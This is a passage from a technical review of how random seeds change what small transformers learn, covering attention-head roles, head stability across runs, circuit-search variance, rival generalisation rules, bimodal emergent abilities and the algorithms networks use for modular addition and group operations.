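Previous-token heads vary more in their layer than in their timing. In the 14M runs, the strongest previous-token head tended to be in layer 3 or layer 4. Trott suggests that training may have more than one stable outcome, though two adjacent layers are a fairly narrow range in a six-layer model. Across model sizes, the scores showed only some tendency to peak in the middle layers. When Trott divided each head's attention to the previous token by its attention to the current one, the timing results stayed the same but the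 layer results changed.

He measured only where heads attend, not what they contribute to the predictions. A head could attend to the previous token in every seed but pass on different information in each.

### Heads that separate word senses

*Start Making Sense(s)*, which Trott wrote with Pamela Rivière, concerns a more specialised behaviour, distinguishing between meanings of the same word. Its test sentences come in pairs, such as one about a "marinated lamb" and one about a "friendly lamb", with human ratings of how closely the two meanings are related. Rivière and Trott measured how well the distance between a model's internal vectors for the shared word predicts those ratings. In the main Pythia-14M run, the distance explained only 15% of the variation in the ratings at the end of training, and it explained almost as much by step 2,000, after 4.2 billion tokens.

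At about the time the score rose, two heads in layer 3 began to attend from the ambiguous noun to the word that settles its meaning. By the end of training, the stronger head gave that word 76% of its attention on average. Switching off the candidate heads made the model worse at separating the noun's senses.

In these sentences, however, the deciding word always comes immediately before the noun, so a plain previous-token head would attend to it too. When Rivière and Trott inserted a phrase such as "kind of" before the noun, they found that the heads in the 14M model were sensitive to the deciding word's position. Layer 3 is also one of the two layers where Trott found the strongest previous-token heads in models of this size. Any agreement among the nine 14M seeds in the study's appendix may therefore largely repeat his result for previous-token heads. Rivière and Trott found several heads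 in Pythia-410M that were more robust to changes in position, so that size would be a better test of whether seeds share word-sense heads.

### How many heads take each role

The number of heads of each kind can also differ between runs. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, four times trained a two-layer transformer with eight heads per layer, changing only the seed. The table lists the heads of each kind by index, counted from 0. Current-token and previous-token heads are in the first layer and induction heads are in the second.

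| Run | Current-token head | Previous-token heads | Induction heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 and 4 | 6 and 7 |
| 2 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 4 | 6 | 0 and 3 | 1 and 3 |

Every run has all three kinds of head, but two runs have two previous-token heads and two induction heads, while the other two runs have one of each. The repeated head numbers, such as head 6 for induction in runs 1 and 3, are coincidences. The remaining heads mostly seem to help predict common sequences of tokens.

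Wang and colleagues also compared how heads develop. For each head, they estimated how much small random changes to that head's weights alone raise the loss, and tracked this estimate through training. In run 1, heads with the same role had similar curves. The researchers grouped the run 1 curves automatically and applied the same groups to the other three runs, where the groups still mostly matched the heads' roles. A few heads were misclassified, including a previous-token head in run 2 that was placed in the current-token group.

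Some runs lacked a stage seen in the original run, in which the same kind of estimate for the whole model falls while previous-token heads form. Hoogland and colleagues had earlier found this stage in all five of their seeds for the same architecture. Previous-token heads formed in all four of Wang and colleagues' runs, so the runs differed in whether the whole-model estimate visibly fell during that stage.

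The number of induction heads can affect how a model divides its work. In run 1, one of the two induction heads contributed more than the other to predicting repeated patterns with punctuation and special characters, and it mattered more on computer code. A model with only one induction head cannot divide the work this way, even if it copies repeated phrases equally well.

*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) offers a reason why the number of induction heads could vary without much effect on performance. The researchers trained a two-layer transformer with eight heads in its second layer on an artificial task. Each sequence shows two pictures of written characters with random labels, then repeats one of the characters, and the model has to give its label. Several induction heads formed, and their contributions added up. The model still got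 about 98% of the answers right when only the strongest head in the second layer was active, and also when that head was off and the others were on.

The researchers then retrained the network from the same initialization once for each second-layer head, keeping the other second-layer heads inactive throughout. Every head learned the task, but at different speeds. The head that learned fastest alone was also the first to emerge in the full network and the strongest there, and Singh and colleagues suggest that heads may race to reduce the loss. A race cannot fully explain the order, because the second head to emerge in the full network was the third slowest alone. Since all these runs shared one initialization, they do not show how much the outcome varies between seeds. But if many heads can fill the same role, different starting weights could easily make a different head the fastest, or let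 two learn at nearly the same speed.

The connections between heads were also redundant. The network had three previous-token heads, and each was enough to bring at least one of the strongest induction heads above chance. Researchers comparing wiring between seeds therefore can't assume that each induction head works with only one previous-token head.

### Matching every head across refits

The studies described so far looked for heads with known roles. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) asked how closely any head in one run resembles a head in another, whatever its role. They trained 26 configurations of GPT-style models with 2 to 12 layers. They trained each configuration with up to 8 layers 50 times, and the 12-layer model, GPT-2 small, five times.

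To compare two heads, they gave both models the same prompts and computed the cosine similarity of the heads' attention matrices. This is 1 if the two matrices have the same proportions and 0 if the heads never attend to the same place. Averaged over prompts, it gives a similarity s. The stability of a head h is then

S(h) = average over other runs of [ max s(h, h′) ]

with the maximum taken over all heads h′ in the same layer of the other run. This takes care of the permutation symmetry, since the best match can have any number.

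Attention heads in early and late layers were more stable than those in middle layers, and the drop in the middle was larger in deeper models. In an 8-layer model with 8 heads per layer, average stability was 1.0 in the first layer and about 0.70 in the fifth. Letting a head match heads in any layer raised the scores only slightly. Most heads still had their best match in the same layer, but middle-layer heads matched heads in neighbouring layers more often than other heads did.

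The measure allows several heads in one run to share the same best match in another, which complicates comparisons between layers. For example, if all eight heads in a layer attend almost entirely to the first token, each has a near-perfect match in every other run, though none has a distinct counterpart. Bali and colleagues found that heads within early and late layers resemble one another, while those in middle layers are more distinct. Some of the high stability outside the middle layers could therefore come from similarity among heads in the same layer. Requiring each head to have its own match would be a stricter test.

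A score of 0.70 also needs a baseline, because unrelated heads can score well on short prompts. Take a perfect previous-token head and a head that spreads its attention evenly over all available positions. On a prompt of n tokens, their cosine similarity is

√( (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n) / n )

Bali and colleagues found that stability falls sharply as prompts grow from 5 to 50 tokens, and attribute the fall to more varied interactions between tokens. Part of the fall may come from arithmetic, which gives 0.68 for 5 tokens and 0.30 for 50.

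Replacing Adam with AdamW, a version that adds a separate weight decay, made heads more similar across seeds in the deeper models and in all attention-only models, with little change in perplexity. Kwok and colleagues found that weight decay makes runs more sensitive to small changes, but they measured whether runs ended in the same region of weight space. Both findings could hold, because two runs could end in different regions and still contain heads with similar attention patterns.

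Bali and colleagues also compared the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. They used centred kernel alignment, which measures whether two models place the same inputs at similar relative distances, and found the residual stream consistently more stable than the heads. Different heads could plausibly add up to similar totals, since later layers receive only the total. But the two stability scores come from different measures, so the size of the gap between them has no clear meaning.

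The researchers measured the importance of individual heads by switching them off and recording the change in perplexity. The correlation between a head's stability and its importance was small and noisy, but became more negative in later layers, where less stable heads tended to matter somewhat more. This does not support the idea that seeds differ only in dispensable heads.

### One task, six seeds

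Xu tested whether models trained from different seeds use the same heads to solve a specific task. He trained a 51-million-parameter model with 8 layers of 16 heads on children's stories, using six seeds. Some of the training texts contained a code word that the model had to retrieve later in the text, and it learned to do so in all six runs.

To find the responsible heads, Xu collected each head's output at the question for 2,000 prompts and computed its participation ratio, which estimates how many directions the outputs use:

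participation ratio = exp( −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ ), with pᵢ = σᵢ² / Σ σⱼ²

The σᵢ are the singular values of the table of outputs, with one row per prompt. The ratio is 1 if a head produces the same output for every code word, and 20 if its outputs spread evenly over 20 directions. With seed 42, the ratio for four heads in layer 0 rose from about 2 at step 400 to more than 20 by step 1,000, while the model was learning the task. These heads also attended strongly to the place where the code word first appeared.

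Xu stresses that each seed produced a different list of heads. By itself, that is what the permutation symmetry predicts, even for runs that work identically. The layers are more informative. Seed 42's heads were all in layer 0, whereas those of the other five seeds were all in layers 5 to 7. Xu then switched off the heads of seeds 42 and 271 in each other's models and measured the share of code words that the model retrieved:

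| Heads switched off | Seed 42, step 4,000 | Seed 271, step 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.843 | 0.526 |
| Seed 42's four heads (layer 0) | 0.151 | 0.251 |
| Seed 271's four heads (layers 6 and 7) | 0.838 | 0.273 |
| Random heads in layers 6 and 7 | 0.844 | 0.518 |

Seed 42 does not need the late layers for this task, since its accuracy was still 0.826 with all 32 heads in layers 6 and 7 switched off. In seed 271, however, switching off its four late heads halved accuracy, while switching off random ones barely changed it. This difference in layer position can't be an effect of how the heads are numbered.

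The effect of switching off seed 42's heads in seed 271 is harder to interpret. Xu concludes that the same four layer-0 heads belong to the circuit in both runs, although a figure caption in the paper describes heads from other seeds as having no effect. There are 1,820 ways to choose four heads from 16, so independently initialized runs would be very unlikely to use the same four. More probably, switching off almost any four layer-0 heads would harm seed 271. Xu does not report the control that could settle this, which is switching off random layer-0 heads in seed 271.

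The two models were also at different points in learning, with seed 271 retrieving only about half of the code words. The setup description gives an optimizer setting, β₂ = 0.95, specifically for seed 42, the seed with the unusual layer, although Xu writes elsewhere that all six runs shared their hyperparameters. If the runs did not share them, the contrast between layers would not be due to the seed alone.

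### Repeating the search on a single model

Methods for finding circuits have some variability of their own, which can look like a difference between seeds. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, measured it by searching the same model several times. They used an automated method called ACDC, which treats a network as a graph whose edges carry information from one component to another. Starting with all the edges, it considers them one at a time:

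1. Replace the signal along the edge with the signal from a corrupted prompt, in which the information needed for the task is missing.
2. Compute the KL divergence between the full model's predictions and the new ones.
3. Delete the edge if the divergence is below a threshold.

The edges that remain are the circuit. In Pythia-410M, with 80,581 edges, a typical circuit kept about 4% of them.

Bayat Makou and colleagues searched five Pythia models, from 70M to 1.4B parameters, for circuits that continue a repeated sequence of unrelated words. They used four sets of prompts, each with words from a different frequency range, and a fifth set that mixed them. They ran each search three times, which gave 75 circuits. Even with words from the same frequency range, repeated searches of one model returned different edges. Each repeat also used new prompts, so some of the variation comes from the sample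 of words.

The circuits for different word-frequency ranges did the same job. Edges that appeared in only one range's circuit also helped with words from other ranges. In every model above 70M parameters, a core of edges shared by most of the ranges recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Networks contain redundant paths, and small differences between prompts can determine which path the method deletes first.

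However, the tests can detect real differences. The researchers trained small transformers on a task with two rules, copying from the prompt or recalling a memorised answer. In six of these models, direct tests showed that the two rules relied on different components, and the circuit search found differences in both structure and function.

Bali and colleagues mention a related problem with sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break a model's activations into interpretable features. The autoencoders do not find one canonical set of concepts, even when they reconstruct the activations accurately. Differences in features between two seeds may therefore come partly from the autoencoders.

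A comparison between seeds should therefore include several searches of each seed. Suppose two circuits found in the same run share 40% of their edges on average, and two circuits from different runs, with their heads matched by behaviour, also share 40%. That overlap would be no evidence that the seeds work differently. If circuits from different runs shared only 10%, the cause could be a real difference between the seeds or a poor matching of their heads. Switching off heads helps to separate these explanations, because it tests what each run depends on without matching its heads to another run's. Xu's result for the late layers comes from this kind of test.

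## Runs that learn different rules from the same data

Sometimes two rules fit the training data equally well. Two runs can then learn different rules and score the same on new examples similar to the training data, but give different answers on inputs where the rules conflict.

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) found large differences in the rules that runs learned from the same data in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. They took one trained BERT model and trained it further 100 times on MNLI, a task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Only the order of the examples and the starting weights of the final classifier varied. All 100 runs scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on new MNLI examples, and pairs of runs gave the same label to 93.1% of examples on average.

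They then tested the runs on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to expose shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence follows from any other sentence that contains all its words. This fails when the subject and object are swapped, because "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". On such pairs, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% across runs and averaged 19%, while guessing would give 50%. The seed mattered only for some constructions. When the first sentence was passive, as in "the senators were helped by the managers", no run scored above 4%.

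The scores are spread out rather than split into two groups. If every run had scored either 0% or 66%, a mean of 19% would imply a standard deviation of 30 points, but the measured value was 17. However, *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) recounts a later finding that grouping the runs by their accuracy on these shortcut tests gives almost the same groups as sorting them by whether a barrier separates their weights. Runs that use the shortcut and runs that don't therefore seem to lie in different basins.

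Some variation between test scores is sampling noise. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports 1,000 runs of BERT-Base on MRPC, the paraphrase task described earlier. The standard deviation of the error rate was 0.80 points on the test set, but an estimated 0.21 points in underlying performance. Sampling noise of this size cannot explain a range of 66 points.

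### Question formation

Turning English statements into yes-or-no questions provides a cleaner test, because researchers can state both rules exactly. Given "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", the network should produce "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" The linear rule moves the first auxiliary verb (such as "does") to the front. The hierarchical rule, which is correct for English, moves the auxiliary of the main clause. Both rules give the right answer here, but they disagree about "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move":

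| Rule | Resulting question |
|---|---|
| Linear | Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move? |
| Hierarchical | Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move? |

The training questions all fit both rules, but the final test uses only statements on which the rules disagree. A run that always applies the hierarchical rule scores 100% on this test, and one that always applies the linear rule scores 0%. A run that scores in between applies neither rule consistently.

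The training data also includes statements that the network only has to copy. Some are centre-embedded, with a clause between the subject and its verb, like "who doesn't sing" above. Others are right-branching, with the extra clause at the end. To predict the words of a centre-embedded statement, the network has to track which verb belongs to which subject, although copying the statement does not show it how to form the question.

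Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, trained a six-layer transformer with 50 seeds on each of several mixes of these statements. Every run scored perfectly on new questions of the kind used in training. None of the 50 seeds learned the hierarchical rule when the mix had no centre-embedded statements to copy, but the runs strongly favoured that rule when all the copied statements were centre-embedded.

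With mixed data, many runs swung between the rules during training. Qin and colleagues measured this by testing each run every 2,000 steps and averaging the size of the change in accuracy:

total variation = (1/|T|) · Σ |Acc_t − Acc_{t−1}|

Total variation is the average absolute change in accuracy between consecutive checkpoints. A run whose accuracy alternates between 20% and 80% has a total variation of 0.6, while one that climbs steadily from 0% to 100% over 150 checkpoints has a total variation of less than 0.01. Every stable run finished near 0% or 100% accuracy, whatever share of the copied statements was right-branching. When that share was 10%, some stable runs finished near 0% and others near 100%.

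Qin and colleagues note that the two clusters are clear only when they leave out the unstable runs. The final score of an unstable run depends partly on when training happens to stop.

The variety of the data also affects stability. Qin and colleagues measured variety by counting the different sentence structures among the copied statements, ignoring the words. With fewer than 5 structures, runs were stable but memorised those structures and did not apply either rule generally. With 5 to 20, training was unstable. With at least 50, runs reliably learned the hierarchical rule. The seed therefore matters most when the data is too varied to memorise but not varied enough for runs to learn a general rule reliably.

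*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* found a similar result with bracket strings. It trained 270 classifiers on strings that either had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and were properly nested, or had unequal numbers and were not properly nested. All reached at least 99% accuracy on strings of these two kinds. On strings with equal numbers but wrong nesting, most fell into two clusters, one that used only the counts and one that used the nesting. A small third cluster used only the first bracket. The classifiers also differed in depth, width and weight decay, so the seed alone did not produce these clusters. No one-layer model learned the nesting rule, while deeper models could learn either rule, depending on the settings and the seed.

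The attention patterns on ordinary strings helped predict which rule a classifier would apply to the unusual ones. Researchers may therefore be able to tell such runs apart without examples on which the rules disagree. But the heads with these patterns did not always implement the predicted rule, and some suppressed it.

### Hundreds of seeds at each model size

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) studied how the distribution of results over seeds changes with model size. They found many bimodal distributions, in which results form two separate clusters, such as success and failure.

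The question-formation experiments used 80 seeds per setting. When 90% of the copied statements were centre-embedded, three-layer models formed a single cluster around 70% accuracy, while most six-layer models scored 100% and some scored 0%. The larger models were better at applying one rule consistently. Even when all the copied statements were centre-embedded, some runs learned the linear rule.

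They also trained small transformers from scratch on two tasks that test whether a model can handle longer sequences than it saw in training. One is addition, with the answer written last digit first and markers showing which digits line up. The other is counting from one number to another.

| | Addition | Counting |
|---|---|---|
| Seeds per model size | 200 | 250 |
| Longest training sequence | 35 | 30 |
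| Test length | 40 | 60 |
| Widths tested | 1 to 12 heads, with 6 layers | 1 to 16 heads, with 4 layers |
| Depths tested | 1 to 12 layers, with 8 heads | 1 to 8 layers, with 8 heads |

The smallest addition models all failed at the test length. At many larger sizes, the runs split into a low cluster and a high cluster, and at the largest sizes most runs were in the high cluster. One-layer counting models were nearly perfect at length 30, but all of them failed at length 60, regardless of width.

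The second cluster appeared abruptly rather than splitting gradually from the first. For addition, Zhao and colleagues report this change at three layers or two heads, which they interpret as the minimum capacity the task requires. Most seeds succeeded only at larger sizes. The exact threshold is less certain than they report, because an appendix lists the two-layer addition models among the most clearly bimodal.

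### How a gradual change can look like a jump

Suppose a fraction p of runs succeed and score 90%, and the rest score 5%. The mean score is

mean = 90p + 5(1 − p) = 5 + 85p

which rises in a straight line as p grows. The most common score is 5% while p is below 0.5 and 90% once p is above it:

| Share of successful runs, p | Mean score | Most common score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 13.5% | 5% |
| 0.45 | 43.3% | 5% |
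| 0.55 | 51.8% | 90% |
| 0.90 | 81.5% | 90% |

Most scaling studies train one run per size. Suppose a successful run scores 90%, a failed run scores 5%, and the chance of success at five increasing sizes is 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. With one run per size, the curve has a 57% chance of jumping once from 5% to 90% and staying there, a 41% chance of falling back to 5% at least once after a success, and a 2% chance of being flat. The size at which a single jump occurs also depends on luck. Averaging a few runs per size reduces this noise only slowly. Where the chance of success is 0.5, the mean score of five runs still has a standard deviation of 19 points.

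Zhao and colleagues demonstrated this by drawing a separate scaling curve for each seed number and scoring its shape with two existing measures. If I is the difference between the highest and lowest scores, counted as positive when the highest comes at a larger size, then

linearity = I / root mean square of the steps between successive sizes

breakthroughness = I / root median square of the same steps

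A curve with values of 5, 6, 7, 90 and 91 has a linearity of 2.1 and a breakthroughness of 86, while a steady climb from 5 to 91 in four equal steps scores 4 on both. On the counting task, seed 93 had the most sudden curve of the 250 and seed 205 the most linear, although the data and settings were the same. Zhao and colleagues point out that the same seed number gives unrelated starting weights at different model sizes, so each curve is effectively a series of independent draws.

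The addition results resemble the mixture model. The most common score jumped at a certain size, while the share of runs above 20% accuracy and the average score of those runs both rose gradually, except from two to three layers, where successful runs first appeared in substantial numbers.

The mixture can also explain why performance sometimes falls as models grow. On the counting task, mean accuracy first fell and then rose as width increased, but the average among successful runs rose throughout. The mean dipped because a smaller share of runs succeeded. For example, if the accuracy of successful runs improves from 80% to 90% while their share drops from 0.8 to 0.5, and failed runs stay at 5% accuracy, the mean falls from 65% to 47.5%.

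### Whether the choice of metric causes the jump

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so it can't be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller ones. Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that such jumps in ability may come from the choice of metric. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises their argument: accuracy and exact match can jump while the loss or the probability of each token changes smoothly.

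For example, a model that gets each digit of a 40-digit answer right with probability q, independently of the others, achieves an exact match with probability q⁴⁰. Raising q from 0.90 to 0.99 raises the exact-match rate from 1.5% to 67%. A metric like this could even create two clusters of seeds, by pushing the scores of runs with moderately different values of q towards 0% and 100%.

Zhao and colleagues therefore repeated their analysis with a continuous measure. For each test sequence they took the loss on the token that the model predicted worst, and then averaged over sequences:

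error = average over sequences of [ max over tokens of the loss ]

They used the worst token because errors are rare, and an average over all tokens would hide them. The addition runs still formed two clusters under this measure. The counting runs clustered less clearly, and their failed runs had a wide range of losses.

These results suggest that thresholds in the metric don't explain everything, and that an ability doesn't become available to every run at one particular size. Metric effects and random success can both occur in the same task, so a published curve with one run per size cannot show how much each contributed.

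The argument about metrics has other weaknesses. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, objects that performance on some tasks, including modular arithmetic and translation from French, remains discontinuous under the alternative metrics. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) argues that a smooth metric can improve even when a model has learned nothing about the questions. Its example uses the Brier score, which sums the squared errors of the predicted probabilities. Suppose the right answers are spread evenly over four options and a model ignores the questions. If it always gives option A a probability of 1, its average Brier score is 1.5. If it instead gives every option a probability of 1/4, its score falls to 0.75, which is much better.

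### Larger models with a redrawn last layer

Training a large language model from scratch 80 times would cost too much. Zhao and colleagues instead took trained Qwen2.5 models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, and replaced the final attention layer and the output layer with random weights. They then trained all the weights on a mix of news text and MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions on many subjects. With the 0.5-billion-parameter model and 80 different random replacements, the results depended on the share of MMLU in the mix:

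| MMLU share | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|
| 5% | Near 0% for most runs |
| 10% | One cluster near 0%, another at 25% or above |
| Above 20% | Around or above 25% for all runs |

Guessing among four options gives 25% on average, so a score near 0% means the model was not producing valid answers. The two clusters therefore mainly separate runs that relearned the answer format from runs that did not. Some runs in the upper cluster also recovered some of the original model's knowledge.

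The 10% mix also produced more than one cluster when Zhao and colleagues measured the loss instead of accuracy. They confirmed this with Hartigan's dip test, which compares the observed distribution with the closest distribution that has a single peak:

dip = min over single-peaked F of [ max over x of |F_observed(x) − F(x)| ]

Here each F is a cumulative distribution, the share of runs at or below x. For two narrow clusters that are far apart, the dip is about half the smaller cluster's share, so an even split gives about 0.25 and a 90–10 split only 0.05. The test is therefore less sensitive when few runs fail or few succeed. A significant result rejects a single peak but does not show that there are exactly two. For the Qwen runs, p was below 0.001. Zhao and colleagues also report a significant result for question formation, without giving the p-value.

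By contrast, the pretraining loss over 80 seeds had a single, nearly symmetric peak. Runs can have almost equal loss and different abilities because a narrow ability affects few tokens. If an ability lowers the loss by 2 nats on one token in 10,000, it lowers the average loss by only 0.0002. The standard deviation of the loss between Kim and colleagues' seeds was about 0.008, 40 times as large. *Slicing and Dicing* (2026) reports a similar contrast over five seeds of a 50-million-parameter model, where the loss had a standard deviation of 0.01 on a collection of web text and 0.17 on the yes-or-no questions of BoolQ.

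The main limitation of the Qwen experiment is that all the runs share most of their pretrained weights, so it measures how reliably a damaged model relearns a task, not how often independently pretrained models learn it. McCoy and colleagues, whose runs also shared pretrained weights, conjectured that repeating the pretraining would increase the variation. But removing the output layer may make formatting failures more likely, so the experiment could also overstate the variation between normal runs.

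With 10% MMLU, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model consistently scored around or above 25%, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to its size. But they trained it for five passes through the data and the smaller model for only two, so the longer training could also explain the result. They also give the number of seeds for the larger model as 80 in one place and 20 in another.

### Repeated pretraining runs

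Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, using the fifty PolyPythias runs, which were pretrained fully independently. In one task, the model sees a string and then the same string without its last token, which it has to supply. All ten runs at 160M and all ten at 410M gave the right answer by the end of training, but at smaller sizes some seeds never did. The successful runs began to answer correctly at widely different training steps, and larger models did so earlier on average.

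The probability of the correct token also rose sharply, often within a single interval between checkpoints, so the jump was not just an effect of counting answers as right or wrong. To find what had changed, Baherwani and colleagues took the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the first successful checkpoint and imposed them on the checkpoint before it. This recovered most of the improvement. In the copying task, the transferred patterns included those of a previous-token head and a head that attends to the token to be copied.

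Differences in onset can produce bimodal outcomes at the end of training. If every run eventually makes the same jump, the share of runs that succeed at a given step is the share that have already jumped. Suppose the onsets of a small model's runs are spread evenly between steps 40,000 and 240,000, and those of a larger model's runs between steps 20,000 and 120,000. At step 143,000, where the Pythia runs end, about half of the small model's runs and all of the larger model's runs would succeed. In that case, some failed runs would succeed with more training. This is less likely for question-formation runs that have settled on the linear rule, although some networks switch to the hierarchical rule very late.

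These onsets are more scattered than the timing Trott found for previous-token heads in the same models, but the two studies measured different things. Trott tracked the best head's average attention over ten stories, while Baherwani and colleagues tested one example per task and acknowledge that the onset varies between examples of the same task. When they used several copying examples, only seven of the ten 410M runs copied all of them correctly, though all ten had solved the original one. Copying a single string therefore does not show that a run has fully learned to copy. One of the seven was seed 4, the outlier run with the worst benchmark accuracy.

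Two other papers report similar problems in different kinds of training. In *Reinforcement Learning for Symbolic Equation Solving* (2026), some seeds got stuck while others escaped and solved many more equations. The study reports one mean for all seeds and another for those that escaped, because the overall mean is a poor summary of two groups. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026), single runs seemed to show a hard limit on what networks of about 12,000 weights could learn. The limit disappeared when the study compared success rates over at least ten seeds.

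## Algorithm choice and grokking time in small networks

Addition modulo p means adding two whole numbers and keeping the remainder after division by p, so 60 + 50 modulo 97 is 13. A network learns the task from examples in which each number is an arbitrary symbol. Every correct method of modular addition gives the same answers, unlike the rival rules in the question-formation task, which give different answers on some inputs. Researchers can therefore only tell the methods apart by looking inside the network.

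### Numbers as angles

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, worked out how a one-layer transformer adds modulo 113. It places the numbers around a circle, so that the number a has the angle

w · a, with w = 2πk/p

where the frequency k is a whole number. Adding two angles adds the numbers, and a full turn around the circle removes a multiple of p. The network then gives each possible answer c the score

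score(c) = cos( w(a + b − c) )

which reaches its maximum of 1 at the right answer.

A single frequency separates the right answer poorly from its neighbours. With p = 59 and k = 1, the right answer scores 1 and an answer that is off by one scores 0.994. At k = 25, the same wrong answer scores −0.887. If the network adds the scores from both frequencies, the right answer gets 2 and the wrong one gets 0.11. Nanda and colleagues' transformer used five frequencies.

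### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, described two ways to get from the angles of a and b to the score. The clock algorithm multiplies the coordinates of the two points on the circle:

cos w(a + b) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb

sin w(a + b) = sin wa · cos wb + cos wa · sin wb

This gives the point at angle w(a + b), like moving a clock hand forward by b hours. Comparing that point with the point for c gives the score above.

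The pizza algorithm averages the two points instead of multiplying their coordinates. Their midpoint is

cos( w(a − b)/2 ) · ( cos( w(a + b)/2 ), sin( w(a + b)/2 ) )

All pairs with the same remainder have midpoints on one line through the centre, like a cut across a pizza. The network identifies the line by taking absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is roughly cos 2t, and doubling the angle w(a + b)/2 gives the angle of the answer. The resulting score is

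score(c) = |cos( w(a − b)/2 )| · cos( w(a + b − c) )

The extra factor is a weakness when a and b lie almost opposite each other on the circle, because their midpoint is then near the centre and carries little information. With p = 59, k = 1 and a − b = 29, the factor is 0.027. At k = 2 it is 0.999 for the same pair, so a network with several frequencies can still answer correctly.

The formulas suggest two tests. One uses gradients, which measure how the score would respond to small changes in the vectors E_a and E_b that represent the two numbers:

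gradient symmetry = average cosine similarity of ∂score/∂E_a and ∂score/∂E_b

A pizza network uses only the sum of the vectors, so the two gradients are identical and the symmetry is 1. In an ideal clock network, the similarity for a pair is cos(w(a − b)), which averages to 0 over all pairs. The other test checks whether the score of the right answer depends on a − b, as it does in a pizza network but not in a clock network.

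Zhong and colleagues found that transformers with ordinary attention tended to learn the clock algorithm, while networks whose attention was fixed to be uniform tended to learn the pizza algorithm. The algorithm therefore depends partly on the architecture, but they also report that small changes to the initialization or training settings can change it. Some of their networks ran both algorithms at once or used more complicated methods.

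### What the seed changes

The frequencies vary from seed to seed for a reason similar to why head numbers are arbitrary. Multiplying every number by 2 modulo p keeps every true equation a + b = c true, but a wave of frequency 2 in the old numbering has frequency 1 in the new one. Neither a random initialization nor a random choice of training pairs favours one numbering over another, so for a prime p, every frequency is equally likely to appear in a run. With p = 113, there are 56 distinct frequencies and about 3.8 million ways to choose five of them.

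The use of waves is much more consistent. *Grokking vs. Learning* (Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues, 2025) compared networks that grokked modular addition with networks that learned it without a long delay, changing only the overall scale of the starting weights. It measured how concentrated each neuron's weights were in particular Fourier components, each a single sine or cosine wave. The measure is 1 if the weights contain one component and 1/2 if they divide equally between two. The average was 0.43 in the grokked networks and 0.53 in the others, so in both groups a typical neuron's weights consisted mostly of the sine and cosine of one frequency.

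The other task showed more variation between seeds. A small image network had to classify patterns of up and down spins on a 16 × 16 grid as ordered or disordered. The patterns came from the Ising model, a standard model of magnetism. Most networks relied on the energy, which measures how many neighbouring spins disagree. But in three seeds of the grokking group, many neurons followed the magnetization, the sum of all the spins.

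### From modular addition to other groups

Addition modulo p is an example of a group, a set of operations that can be combined and undone. Another is S5, the 120 ways of rearranging five objects, where the order of two rearrangements can affect the result. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed one algorithm for all finite groups. It uses representations, which assign a matrix ρ(a) to each element a so that multiplying matrices matches combining elements. The score of an answer c is

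score(c) = trace( ρ(a) · ρ(b) · ρ(c⁻¹) )

where c⁻¹ undoes c and the trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. For modular addition, this reduces to the cosine score. For one representation of S5, the trace equals the number of objects that a rearrangement leaves in place, minus one. If c is right, doing b and a and then undoing c leaves all five objects in place and scores 4. A wrong answer that differs by one swap leaves three in place and scores 2.

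Chughtai and colleagues reported mixed evidence for universality. Networks with different seeds and architectures all seemed to use this family of algorithms, but which representations they learned, and in what order, varied from run to run.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) disputed this reading in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*. They studied similar networks on S5 and S6 and concluded that the neurons track cosets, the equal-sized blocks into which a subgroup divides a group. For example, S5 divides into five blocks according to where each rearrangement sends object 3. If b sends object 3 to position 5, and a sends whatever is at position 5 to position 2, then b followed by a sends object 3 to position 2. A network could find the answer by combining several such facts, without multiplying any matrices.

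The two accounts are hard to separate because their predictions overlap. A neuron that responds to one of these blocks also appears as a pattern in the representation that counts unmoved objects, so evidence that a network's weights are concentrated in that representation fits both accounts.

### One algorithm at different levels

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) tested such explanations more strictly in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* by turning each one into a proof that a given network reaches at least a certain accuracy. The proof had to be faster than checking every input, which is possible only if the explanation captures something about how the network works. Proofs based on their own account, which combines elements of both earlier ones, guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained on S5, but not for the rest. Proofs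 based on either earlier account alone gave no useful guarantee, which is good evidence that both were incomplete.

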